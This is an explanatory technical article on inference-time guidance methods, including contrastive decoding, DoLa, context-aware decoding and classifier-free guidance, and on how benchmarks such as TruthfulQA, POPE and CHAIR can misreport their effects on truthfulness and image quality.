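# Side Effects and Limits of Steering Language Models Toward Truthfulness at Inference Time

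## What is inference-time guidance, and what would it mean for it to remove an error?

Inference-time guidance is a family of techniques that change what a trained generative model produces without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. At each step of generation, extra computation pushes the output toward a property the user wants, such as a closer match to the prompt or fewer false statements. A number called the guidance strength sets how hard the push is. Image generators made the technique popular. In the early 2020s researchers applied it to language models, often hoping to reduce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the model's input.

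Guidance is attractive because it avoids the expense of retraining a large model and needs only access to the model's predictions or internal activations. Judging the result is difficult because a model can stop giving a wrong answer in several ways, and only one of them is to give the right answer.

### How a language model picks a word

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. The model computes a score called a logit, which can be any real number, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with a four-word vocabulary and the opening "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become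 probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

A decoding method chooses the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all", so the same prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "the" comes up about one time in three. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text and the model predicts the next one. Lowering a setting called temperature makes sampling more like greedy decoding. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 before the softmax raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and dividing them by 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods, that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that greedy decoding can miss a likely word that comes after a less likely one.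 Pure sampling too often picks odd words from the many that have low probability.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling affects what an experiment on guidance can detect. Under greedy decoding, guidance has no visible effect until it changes which token ranks first, after which the rest of the answer may differ. Under sampling, even small shifts in probability show up over enough runs, but two runs of the same unguided model also differ.

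### Extrapolating past the better prediction

Many guidance methods for language models make two predictions of the same next token, a better one and a worse one, and combine them like this:

guided = better + w × (better − worse)

When w is zero, the result is the better prediction, and raising w moves the result past it, away from the worse one. Wang and colleagues give this formula as the general form of contrastive decoding, and *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) applies it to images. Classifier-free guidance, the standard method in image generators, also fits this formula.

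Continuing the toy example, suppose a weaker model produces the same four logits except that it scores "the" at 0.3 instead of 0.9. The gap is 0.6 for "the" and zero for every other word. At w = 1, guidance adds 0.6 to the logit for "the", which rises to 1.5, above the logit for "all", and the probability of "the" goes from 0.33 to 0.47. The two words tie at w = 0.5, so greedy decoding picks "all" below that strength and "the" above it. The calculation includes no measure of truth. In this case "all" was the right word, since the phrase comes from the title of a Douglas Adams novel, so under greedy decoding, guidance stronger than 0.5 introduces an error.

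The worse prediction can come from a smaller model, from an early layer of the same model, or from the same model with part of its prompt missing. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses models that run one block of layers several times before each token. The first pass can serve as the worse prediction, which requires especially little extra computation. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, the method raised one model's first-attempt success rate from 61.88% to 73.33%. It also raised a sibling model's score by 3.5 points on a set of science questions, but lowered it by 1.7 points on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense pronoun resolution.

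*Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), a paper on image generators, offers an explanation for why moving away from a worse prediction can help. A weaker version of the same model tends to make similar but larger errors in the same places, so the difference between the two predictions points away from the error. This holds only if both versions err in the same way. The paper tests this by corrupting a good image model to two different degrees. Guiding the lightly corrupted copy with the more heavily corrupted one restored image quality to that of the intact model. Outside such an experiment, nobody deliberately gives the two models matching errors.

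Activation steering instead adds a vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, so it needs no second prediction. For example, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) located directions inside a model that separate true answers from false ones and shifted the activations along them at every token.

### True to the world, or true to the page

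"Truthful" covers two properties in this literature, and an answer can have one without the other. Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, and context-faithfulness is agreement with the text or image that the model was given.

Making a model follow a document it is given often also makes its answer true. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave the language model LLaMA a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many times the country had won. The model answered "Two", in part because its training data was out of date. Because the document is right, a method that makes the model follow it makes the answer both faithful to the document and true.

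In an experiment in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage stating that Paige O'Hara played Captain Phasma in *Star Wars: The Force Awakens*. The model still gave the correct answer, "Gwendoline Christie". They then switched on context-aware decoding, a method from Shi and colleagues that uses the model's prediction from the question without the passage as the worse prediction. The answer changed to "Paige O'Hara", which is more faithful to the passage but false.

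On NQ-Swap, the test behind this example, the change counts as an improvement. The test uses real passages in which the correct name has been replaced with another, to check whether a model answers from the passage it is given. This is worth measuring because users give models documents that are newer or more private than anything in the training data. But a gain on NQ-Swap is no evidence that a model has become more factual, and Lee and colleagues themselves advise checking passages from uncontrolled sources before applying such a method.

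### What the tests count

TruthfulQA, a standard test of factuality for these methods, targets popular misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, in 38 categories, so that some people would answer them falsely. One example is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" They tried a first batch on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, threw out the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They drew on that experience to write the other 380.

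An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore had human judges also rate whether each answer was informative, meaning useful to the asker. Their best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions but answers that were both true and informative to only 21%, so nearly two-thirds of its true answers were uninformative. The human participant gave true answers to 94% and answers that were both true and informative to 87%.

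Human judging is expensive, so later work mostly relies on language models trained or prompted to judge. The way researchers combine the truth and informativeness ratings also affects the result. The steering paper by Li and colleagues uses the product of the two scores as its main metric, while Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, counts the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. On a sample of 100 questions, Sun's unguided model scored 66% for truth, 69% for informativeness and 59% for both together. With contrastive decoding, the figures were 93%, 61% and 57%. Contrastive decoding therefore appears to gain 11 points on the product of the two overall percentages but loses two on the share of answers that are both, which is effectively no change on 100 questions.

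TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice form. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each of several true and false reference answers, then scores either the share of probability on the true ones or whether a true one ranks first. This is quick and needs no judge. But because the model writes no answer of its own, the test cannot detect whether guidance has made its answers vaguer or introduced new falsehoods.

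Lin and colleagues also found that larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. They attribute this to imitation, since a model that fits web text more closely also fits its myths more closely. If so, using a small model as the worse prediction could backfire on these questions. Where the large model gives a superstition more probability than the small one does, the difference between them points toward the superstition. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the smaller models' truth scores were inflated because those models were also less informative. Still, we cannot assume that the weaker model makes the larger error.

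Models that describe images have their own tests, which measure faithfulness to the picture. POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), consists of yes/no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image. Half concern objects that are present and half objects that are absent. The absent objects fall into three levels of difficulty: random objects, objects common across the dataset, and objects that tend to appear alongside what the picture shows. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version now in use, which has 500 images from each of three datasets and 27,000 question-answer pairs in total.

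POPE scores are hard to interpret without the share of "yes" answers. One early model answered yes to every question in the common-object setting. Its accuracy was 50%, because yes was the correct answer to half the questions, but its F1 score was 67. F1, which combines precision and recall, is the test's main metric, so a reader who saw only that score might think the model was modestly competent.

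CHAIR scores free-form captions. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) defined two versions of it in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. The first is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture, and the second is the share of sentences that contain at least one such object. Lower scores are better on both. In their opening example, a captioning model adds a bench to its description of a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One of the three objects mentioned is invented, so the caption scores 0.33 on the first version and 1 on the second.

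The metric covers only 80 types of object, so it misses any other object a caption invents. The score also depends on how much the model writes. In the POPE experiments, when the prompt asked LLaVA for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", its captions grew from 64 to 91 words on average and its share of invented objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. The metric also doesn't penalise omissions, so a caption that mentions only the woman gets a perfect score. For that reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of real objects that the caption mentions.

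### What can happen to an answer

GPT-3 answered the knuckle question by saying that you may develop arthritis, which is false. An intervention might correct this error, so that the model replies that nothing in particular happens. It might instead produce a different falsehood, such as that your fingers grow longer, or an evasion, such as "I have no comment" or something too vague to be wrong. Or it might leave the false claim in place. The same intervention can also turn right answers into falsehoods or evasions.

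How each outcome registers depends on the score in use. For a single TruthfulQA question the bookkeeping looks like this:

| Before → after | Truth score | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| False → true and informative | +1 | +1 |
| False → another falsehood | 0 | 0 |
| False → refusal or vague reply | +1 | 0 |
| False → unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| True and informative → false | −1 | −1 |
| True and informative → refusal or vague reply | 0 | −1 |

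On the truth score alone, swapping the arthritis for "I have no comment" is indistinguishable from a correction. This is a shifted error: an error that an intervention has turned into another failure that the test in use does not count. The last clause matters, because the same swap gains nothing on the joint score, which goes on treating the answer as a failure. Trading one falsehood for another shifts nothing on TruthfulQA, where a competent judge marks both as false. On CHAIR it can. A caption that loses its imaginary bench and acquires an imaginary lamp-post improves its score, since lamp-posts are not among the 80 types, and so does a caption that gets shorter and drops real objects along with the invented one. (A refusal is sometimes the best available answer. For some TruthfulQA questions the reference answer is itself "I have no comment".)

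Lee and colleagues ran context-aware decoding on ordinary passages, which state the true fact, and found that it spoiled 7.1% of the answers that plain sampling got right. When asked for a year in which the US hockey team won the Olympics, with a passage naming 1960 and 1980, the unguided model answered 1960, but the guided model replied that the information was "not provided". When asked who plays Zooey in *I Love You, Man*, the guided model gave the character's name instead of the actor's. They attribute this to the contrast itself, which raises the probability of tokens that would be unlikely without the passage and so doesn't boost an answer the model would already give without it.

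Average scores don't show most of these changes. Sun compared a learned adapter, a small add-on network that adjusts the logits, with greedy decoding on all 817 TruthfulQA questions. The adapter won on 72 and lost on 88, so 160 verdicts changed, but the overall score fell by only 2.0 points, which is not statistically significant. Some of these changes have nothing to do with truthfulness, since switching from greedy decoding to low-temperature sampling alone produced 61 wins and 53 losses. On a smaller sample, the same adapter scored one point higher than greedy decoding, but 2.2 points lower when Sun excluded refusals.

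## What happens to image generators when guidance is turned up?

The side effects of guidance are easiest to see in image generators, where researchers have been varying its strength since 2021. Moderate guidance makes the images sharper and closer to the prompt, but strong guidance makes them garish and more alike. Researchers can now explain much of this mathematically, although their proofs concern simplified models.

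### From noise to a picture

The image generators discussed here are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise in steps. Developers add random noise to real images, in amounts from faint grain to total static, and train a neural network to estimate the original image. Generation starts from pure static. The network estimates the clean image, the sampler (the procedure that runs the steps) moves the noisy image a little way toward that estimate, and these steps repeat until no noise remains. Some samplers, such as DDPM, add a little fresh noise at every step. Others, such as DDIM, add none, so the starting noise alone determines the picture. With perfect estimates and no guidance, both kinds produce the same distribution of images.

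An image generator takes a class label or text prompt as an extra input to its network. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) point out in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that without guidance, even large models tend to produce images that are incoherent and unfaithful to the prompt, for reasons that remain unclear.

The first remedy was classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). It uses a separate classifier that can label noisy images. At each step, the sampler nudges the image to increase the probability that the classifier assigns to the requested label. The method raised the usual quality scores, but those scores also rely on image classifiers, so some of the gain might have come from fooling classifiers in general.

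Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier to settle that question. They trained one network to work both with and without the label by blanking out the label on a random share of the training images. Shares of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, and 50% worked worse. At each step of generation the network runs twice, and the sampler uses this combination:

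guided = (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional

This is the same formula as before, better + w × (better − worse), applied to estimates of the noise in a picture instead of logits. The conditional prediction is the better one. Many later papers write the strength as γ = 1 + w, so γ = 1 is plain conditional sampling and γ = 5 is the same as w = 4.

### Fidelity against variety

Ho and Salimans trained models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generated 50,000 images at each guidance strength, and computed two scores. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises the images easily. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses features extracted by a neural network to measure how far the whole set of generated images is from a set of real ones. It rises if the images look wrong or lack variety, so lower is better.

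| Strength w | FID, 64×64 pixels | Inception Score, 64×64 | FID, 128×128 pixels | Inception Score, 128×128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 0.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 4 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

A little guidance improved both FID and Inception Score. FID was best at w = 0.1 for the small images and w = 0.3 for the larger ones, and after that it got steadily worse while the Inception Score kept rising. (The paper's text describes FID as decreasing over this range, but its tables show it rising.) At w = 4, the larger images had five times the Inception Score and three times the FID of unguided ones.

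The Inception Score is almost certain to rise with guidance, because guidance favours images whose label is easy to recognise, and that raises the score. Anyone who tuned w on the Inception Score alone would have chosen the strongest setting available.

These models are small and old, and their figures are now useful mainly for showing the shape of the curve. Dhariwal and Nichol had already found the same shape with classifier guidance, using precision and recall to measure the two sides of the trade-off separately. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) defines precision as the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall as the share of the real range that the generated images cover. In Dhariwal and Nichol's results, increasing the guidance scale beyond 1.0 raised precision and Inception Score but lowered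 recall. FID, which depends on both precision and recall, was best at an intermediate scale. *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) reports the same trade-off in a diffusion model with discrete rather than continuous states, where raising the guidance strength from 2 to 3 improved Inception Score but worsened FID because the samples became less diverse.

### What strong guidance looks like

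Ho and Salimans noted in a caption that their images at w = 3 had saturated colours. Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, also report simplified compositions and visible artifacts. People accept these effects because text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion generally need strong guidance to follow a prompt well.

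Saturation is simple to measure by converting each image to a colour format with a saturation channel and averaging that channel. *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) reports this average for Stable Diffusion XL. Between γ = 5 and γ = 15, it rose from 0.31 to 0.39, and FID worsened from 91 to 113. The CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well an image matches its prompt, rose slightly from 17.1 to 17.4, so a test of prompt-matching alone would have missed the damage.

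Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, found a sharper decline when the sampler used only ten network evaluations per image. Raising γ from 3 to 9 doubled saturation, from 0.28 to 0.57. ImageReward, a score meant to reflect human preferences, fell from 0.89 to 0.22, and FID worsened from 28.3 to 39.0. The coarse steps caused part of this decline. With twenty evaluations at γ = 9, FID recovered to 29.1 and ImageReward to 0.82, but saturation fell only to 0.48.

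The loss of variety is visible only across many pictures for the same prompt. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026), in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling*, generated corgis in space with FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model. At γ = 1, the samples for each of their prompts differed widely in layout, light, pose and style. By γ = 6.25, a recommended setting for this model, every corgi rode a bicycle in the same pose with a galaxy behind it, and only the lighting and the bicycle varied. Pictures of houses stayed varied at much higher guidance, with different buildings and framing up to γ = 13. Any one of the corgi pictures might be good, so a score that rates images one at a time can't detect that they are nearly identical.

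Even a score designed to measure diversity can fail to reflect a loss of variety. The score Jin and colleagues used was almost the same at γ = 3 (1.07) and γ = 9 (1.08), although most of their strongly guided pictures of a clean bathroom had large windows and cool tones.

### Why the colours saturate

Sadat and colleagues traced the colour problem to the part of the guidance update that is proportional to the picture itself. The network's estimate of the clean picture is a long list of pixel values, and guidance adds a second list to it. This second list is the sum of a part proportional to the picture and a part at right angles to it. Adding the proportional part multiplies every pixel value by the same number, like turning up the contrast on a screen. If that part is 5% of the picture's size and points the same way, guidance at γ = 15 adds it 14 times, which multiplies the pixel values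 by 1 + 14 × 0.05, or 1.7, and it can do so again at the next step.

They checked this by applying the two parts separately. The proportional part alone made the picture more saturated but hardly better than an unguided one, while the remainder alone improved it and kept its colours natural. Their remedy, adaptive projected guidance, shrinks the proportional part.

Song and Lai tested whether the oversaturation comes from an image's low frequencies, which are its broad areas of smooth colour. When they removed the fine detail from both predictions before applying guidance, the images stayed oversaturated. Zeroing the smooth regions that change least from step to step reduced the oversaturation, while zeroing the fast-changing regions did not help and sometimes ruined the picture. Their explanation is that changes in the same direction accumulate. A pixel nudged by +0.1 at every step drifts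 steadily to an extreme, whereas nudges of +0.3 and then −0.2 partly cancel. Strong guidance multiplies all the nudges, which has the most effect where they point in the same direction.

The two accounts probably describe the same process, a small push repeated in the same direction. Both rest on example images and on the success of the remedies they inspired, so neither is proven.

### The distribution that guidance aims at and misses

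The loss of variety needs a different explanation. In theory, guidance aims at a reweighted version of what the model would produce anyway, the tilted distribution:

tilted(x) ∝ p(x | c) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

Here x is a picture, c is the prompt, p(x | c) is the probability of the picture given the prompt, and p(x) is its probability without a prompt. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(c | x), the probability of the prompt given the picture. The tilt therefore favours pictures that are unmistakable examples of what the user asked for.

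Suppose half of a model's dog pictures are close-ups and the other half show a small dog on a distant lawn. Close-ups are ten times as common with the prompt "dog" as without it. Lawn scenes are only five times as common, since similar scenes appear under many other prompts. At w = 1, guidance weights the two kinds 10 to 5, so close-ups make up 67% of the output. At w = 4, the weights are 10⁴ to 5⁴, or 16 to 1, so close-ups make up 94% and few lawn pictures remain, even though there was nothing wrong with them.

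Real samplers do not reach this target. At each noise level, the guided direction is correct for a tilted version of the noisy distributions at that level. But adding noise to a tilted distribution gives a different result from tilting two distributions that already have noise added. The sampler therefore follows a series of targets that are not noised versions of the same distribution.

Bradley and Nakkiran proved the mismatch with an exactly solvable example. The data are single numbers that follow a bell curve centred on zero, with variance 2 without the prompt and 1 with it. The tilted distribution has variance 2/(γ + 1). Guided DDPM produces a variance of roughly 1/γ, while the variance from guided DDIM shrinks exponentially, roughly as 2^(−γ). At γ = 5, the exact variances are 0.22 for DDPM and 0.06 for DDIM, against 0.33 for the tilted distribution. Both samplers narrow the distribution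 too much, and by different amounts, even though they produce the same distribution without guidance.

In the second example, the data form two well-separated clusters and the prompt selects one of them. The tilted distribution is then almost identical to the plain conditional distribution, so guidance should have almost no effect. But at high noise the clusters overlap and the conditional and unconditional predictions differ, so guidance has a strong effect in the early steps. In simulations with perfect predictions, both samplers produced off-centre output, and DDIM's was also lopsided.

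Bradley and Nakkiran also found that, in the limit of very small steps, each guided DDPM step is equivalent to an ordinary denoising step plus a small random move toward a tilted distribution of strength 2γ − 1 at the current noise level. One such move is too short to reach that distribution before the noise level changes.

These results show that guidance can produce samples far from the tilted distribution, but not how large the error is in a real generator. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers tend to behave alike in practice. Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) proved a related theorem about clusters with sharp edges. According to *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), strong guidance in that setting concentrates samples at the edge of the requested cluster, away from its most typical members.

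### Why the samples resemble one another

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, such as dogs facing left, and mode collapse is the loss of some modes in favour of others. Bradley and Nakkiran's examples have only one mode per prompt, so mode collapse cannot occur in them. Pfrommer and colleagues solved a case with several modes, where the conditional distribution is a mixture of bell curves, all equally far from a common centre, and the unconditional distribution is a single bell curve at that centre. They consider this realistic in one respect, because unconditional image models are much cruder than conditional ones.

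In their theorem, guidance first multiplies each mode's variance and its offset from the centre by γ, then reweights the result toward the output produced from a starting noise of exactly zero. The reweighting arises because the magnified mixture would require starting noise with γ times the usual variance. The sampler starts from ordinary noise, so it hardly ever draws the starting points that lead furthest out.

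In the paper's one-dimensional example, half the conditional data cluster around −3 and half around +3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional data follow a bell curve around 0. At γ = 3, the magnified modes sit at −9 and +9 with variance 3. The reweighting then pulls samples back toward 0. By the paper's formula, the median sample on the right-hand side lands near 8.1, about five standard deviations from the center of the original cluster at +3. In a picture, this corresponds to class features exaggerated beyond anything in the training data.

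Both modes keep half the samples here because the zero-noise point lies exactly between them. If the modes were arranged less symmetrically, the one containing the zero-noise output should gain samples from the others. Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on the image model FLUX-Klein-9B, using prompts whose unguided samples split about evenly between two types, such as a subject facing left or right. They generated pictures from 512 starting noises at each guidance strength and had a vision-language model sort them by type. As γ increased, a larger share of the pictures matched the type of the zero-noise picture, as predicted, but the other type did not disappear.

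That survival also follows from the mathematics, because the reweighting behaves like a bell curve whose variance never drops below that of the original modes, however large γ becomes. The output therefore can't shrink to a single point. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX and class-conditional models, samples also moved outward along the predicted directions and showed no net movement along random ones.

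The theorem requires every mode and the unconditional distribution to have the same spread, which Pfrommer and colleagues call unrealistic. On real models, a starting noise of exactly zero often produces a badly flawed picture, so in their experiments they zeroed only the noise's coarse structure. The tests support the direction of the effect more than the exact formula.

Jin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by proving theorems for each stage of sampling, again assuming mixtures of bell curves. In the early, noisy steps, guidance pulls samples toward a magnified average of all the modes. In the middle steps, samples separate into modes. Guidance speeds this up without blocking the weaker modes, but the early pull has already moved most samples too far from a weak mode to reach it. In the late steps, guidance moves the samples within each mode closer together.

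Their tests on real image models fit this account. Lowering guidance in the early steps restored varied layouts to the bathroom pictures. To test the late steps, they started pictures of a futuristic city from the same noise, disturbed them slightly halfway through, and finished them with either weak or strong guidance. The average squared difference between the finished pictures was 0.0103 with weak guidance and 0.0025 with strong guidance, which left the flying cars nearly identical.

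### Why each gain costs more than the last

A better sampler might avoid some of these losses, but Metzer and colleagues gave a short proof that it cannot avoid all of them.

For a picture x and prompt c, let T(x) = log[p(x | c) / p(x)], which is high when the picture is an unmistakable example of the prompt. Any method of generating pictures for the prompt samples from some distribution q. Its alignment gain A is the average of T under q minus the average under plain conditional sampling from p(x | c). Its perception cost C is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p(x | c), which is the average under q of log[q(x) / p(x | c)]. C is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

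In this notation, the tilted distribution at strength w is p(x | c) × e^(wT(x)) / Z(w), where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to one. Write F(w) for log Z(w), and E_q[T] for the average of T under q. The divergence between q and the tilted distribution can't be negative either, and expanding it gives

0 ≤ C[q] − w × E_q[T] + F(w)

so that C[q] ≥ w × E_q[T] − F(w). This is the Gibbs variational bound, and the two sides are equal only when q is the tilted distribution itself. It follows that no distribution with the same cost as the tilt, or a lower one, can have a higher average T. The tilted distributions, one for each w, therefore form a frontier that no sampler, guidance rule or retrained version of the model can cross.

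The slope of the frontier comes from a standard property of such distributions: the derivative F′(w) is the average of T under the tilt. Hence

A(w) = F′(w) − F′(0)

C(w) = w × F′(w) − F(w)

If w rises slightly, A rises at the rate F″(w) and C at the rate w × F″(w), because the two F′ terms in the derivative of C cancel. Dividing one by the other leaves

dC/dA = w

The guidance strength w is the divergence added per further unit of alignment, dC/dA = w (Metzer and colleagues write s for w). Near w = 0, the first gains in alignment add almost no divergence, while at w = 4 each further unit adds four units of divergence. F″(w) is the variance of T among the samples, so as the samples grow more alike, each increase in w also raises alignment less.

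In the dog pictures, going from w = 0 to w = 1 raises A by 0.12 and C by 0.06. Going on to w = 4 raises A by another 0.19 and C by another 0.41, so C rises more than four times as much per unit of A. Metzer and colleagues also proved that the loss of coverage, meaning how much less of the model's full range of images the output spans, equals A + C exactly. Variety therefore falls as A rises, as well as when C does.

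A real sampler does worse than the frontier because it carries its image from one noise level to the next and so never samples from the tilted distribution, for the reason Bradley and Nakkiran identified. Metzer and colleagues measured this gap on DiT-XL/2, an older model trained on ImageNet classes. For zebras, guided sampling did worse than the frontier at every strength they tried, even after they allowed for the slack in their estimate. They found a similar gap for nine other classes.

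The amount of change needed to improve alignment varied a good deal by subject. Goldfish images became better aligned with little change, whereas coral reef images improved little until they had changed considerably, mostly by showing more coral. Across 100 classes, the predicted loss of coverage agreed fairly well with an independent diversity score for the ideal tilt (rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79) and less well for the actual sampler (0.46 to 0.53).

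The theorem assumes that the network's predictions are exact, which is only approximately true of trained models. It also treats any departure from the model's conditional distribution as harmful. If that distribution contains errors, moving away from some of them improves the output. This fits the early rows of Ho and Salimans's table, where a little guidance brought the output closer to real photographs.

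Bradley and Nakkiran simulated one way this can happen. They trained a small network on data with one dominant cluster and several minor ones, and it learned the dominant cluster well and the rest badly. Without guidance, its samples were inaccurate away from the dominant cluster. At γ = 3, nearly all of its samples fell within the dominant cluster, and the output came much closer to that of a perfect model under the same guidance. Guidance kept the sampler away from the minor clusters without correcting the network's errors about them, so the valid samples from those clusters disappeared along with the bad ones.

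## How do the language methods work, and how far does the comparison with images hold?

Most of the language methods either contrast two predictions or steer the model's activations. The theory of image guidance applies fairly well to contrastive methods, with one important gap, but hardly at all to steering.

### A large model against a small one

Contrastive decoding began as a cure for dull text, not false text. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, noticed that small language models repeat themselves and drift off topic even more than large ones. They called the large model the expert and the small one the amateur, and scored each candidate token x by

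score(x) = log p_expert(x) − log p_amateur(x)

with both probabilities conditional on the text so far. In their opening example, the expert gives much of its probability to repeating "Hawaii" and "Honolulu". The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but it wins on this score because the amateur gives it far less.

Used alone, the score can reward nonsense and penalise easy, correct choices. In the same example, the token "NetMessage" got the highest score because its probability under the expert, 3 in a billion, was over 30,000 times its probability under the amateur, 8 in 100 trillion. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so finishing the word "unicorn" scored almost zero, below some bad continuations.

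Li and colleagues dealt with both problems by adding a plausibility constraint, which removes every token whose expert probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. They set the fraction at 0.1:

keep x only if p_expert(x) ≥ 0.1 × (highest p_expert of any token)

"NetMessage" fails this test easily. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so it is chosen whatever its score. But the constraint also preserves confident mistakes. If the expert gives its first choice a probability above 10/11, or about 0.91, all the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that probability, so the constraint removes them. With this threshold, contrastive decoding can't correct a false token to which the expert gives 95%.

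The original score is only the difference between expert and amateur, with no strength setting. In the general formula, better + w × (better − worse), the first term matters less as w grows, and in the limit the difference alone decides the ranking. The original method therefore ranks tokens as guidance would at unlimited strength, and only the plausibility constraint keeps the result close to the expert. *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) adds a strength setting, β. For tokens that pass the constraint, its score is (1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit, which is the image formula with β in place of w.

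The amateur has to make the same kinds of errors as the expert. Li and colleagues used the smallest model in the expert's own family, such as OPT-125M for OPT-13B, which is about a hundred times larger. An n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences, is weaker still, but using one as the amateur made the text worse because it makes too many errors that the expert doesn't share. The image experiment with deliberately corrupted models also depended on the two models sharing errors.

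### A late layer against an early one

Running two models takes extra memory, and many models have no smaller sibling. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, found an amateur inside the model itself. The last step of a language model, the vocabulary head, turns the final layer's activations into logits. They applied that head to an earlier layer as well, which gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. The score is

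score(x) = log q_final(x) − log q_early(x)

with the same plausibility constraint, again at 0.1, and again no strength setting.

For each token, DoLa picks the candidate early layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It is zero if the distributions are identical and never exceeds log 2. For the 32-layer model LLaMA-7B, the candidates are the even-numbered layers in either the lower or the upper half of the network, and the half is chosen using validation data.

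This choice is based on how the model's predictions change across its layers. Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for "was" and for words copied from the question had settled by the middle layers. In another example, the wrong answer "Seattle" has a similar probability in all layers, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", rises in the later ones. Subtracting the early prediction from the final one therefore favours "Olympia".

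This is a reasonable heuristic, but the divergence only measures how much a prediction changed, not whether it became more accurate. If a popular myth emerges in the late layers, DoLa will boost the myth. As a side effect, the contrast sometimes made the model more likely to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a penalty on repeated tokens.

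The constraint needs a further adjustment on multiple-choice tests, where the tester scores reference answers that the model did not write. A single word below the threshold would give the whole answer a probability of zero. To avoid this, Chuang and colleagues replaced such a word's score of minus infinity with −1000. An answer containing one still scores far below an answer without one, so the result depends partly on how the reference answers are worded.

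### With the document and without it

Context-aware decoding, which the first section introduced through its effect on Paige O'Hara, uses one model and two inputs. Shi and colleagues compute the next token from

(1 + α) × logit(x | document, question) − α × logit(x | question)

They set α to 0.5 for writing summaries and to 1 for questions where the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

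Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the image method over to text directly. Their rule, with c for the prompt, is

log p(x) + γ × [log p(x | c) − log p(x)]

Substituting γ = 1 + α and collecting terms gives (1 + α) × log p(x | c) − α × log p(x). A logit differs from a log-probability only by a constant that is the same for every token at a given step, as *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) explains, and the softmax cancels it. The two rules therefore have the same form, and γ = 1.5 is the same strength as α = 0.5. They differ only in what the second prediction leaves out. Shi and colleagues drop the document but keep the question, while Sanchez and colleagues drop nearly the whole prompt. Both papers cite Ho and Salimans.

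After the softmax, either rule gives each token the probability

p(x | c) × [p(x | c) / p(x)]^α / Z

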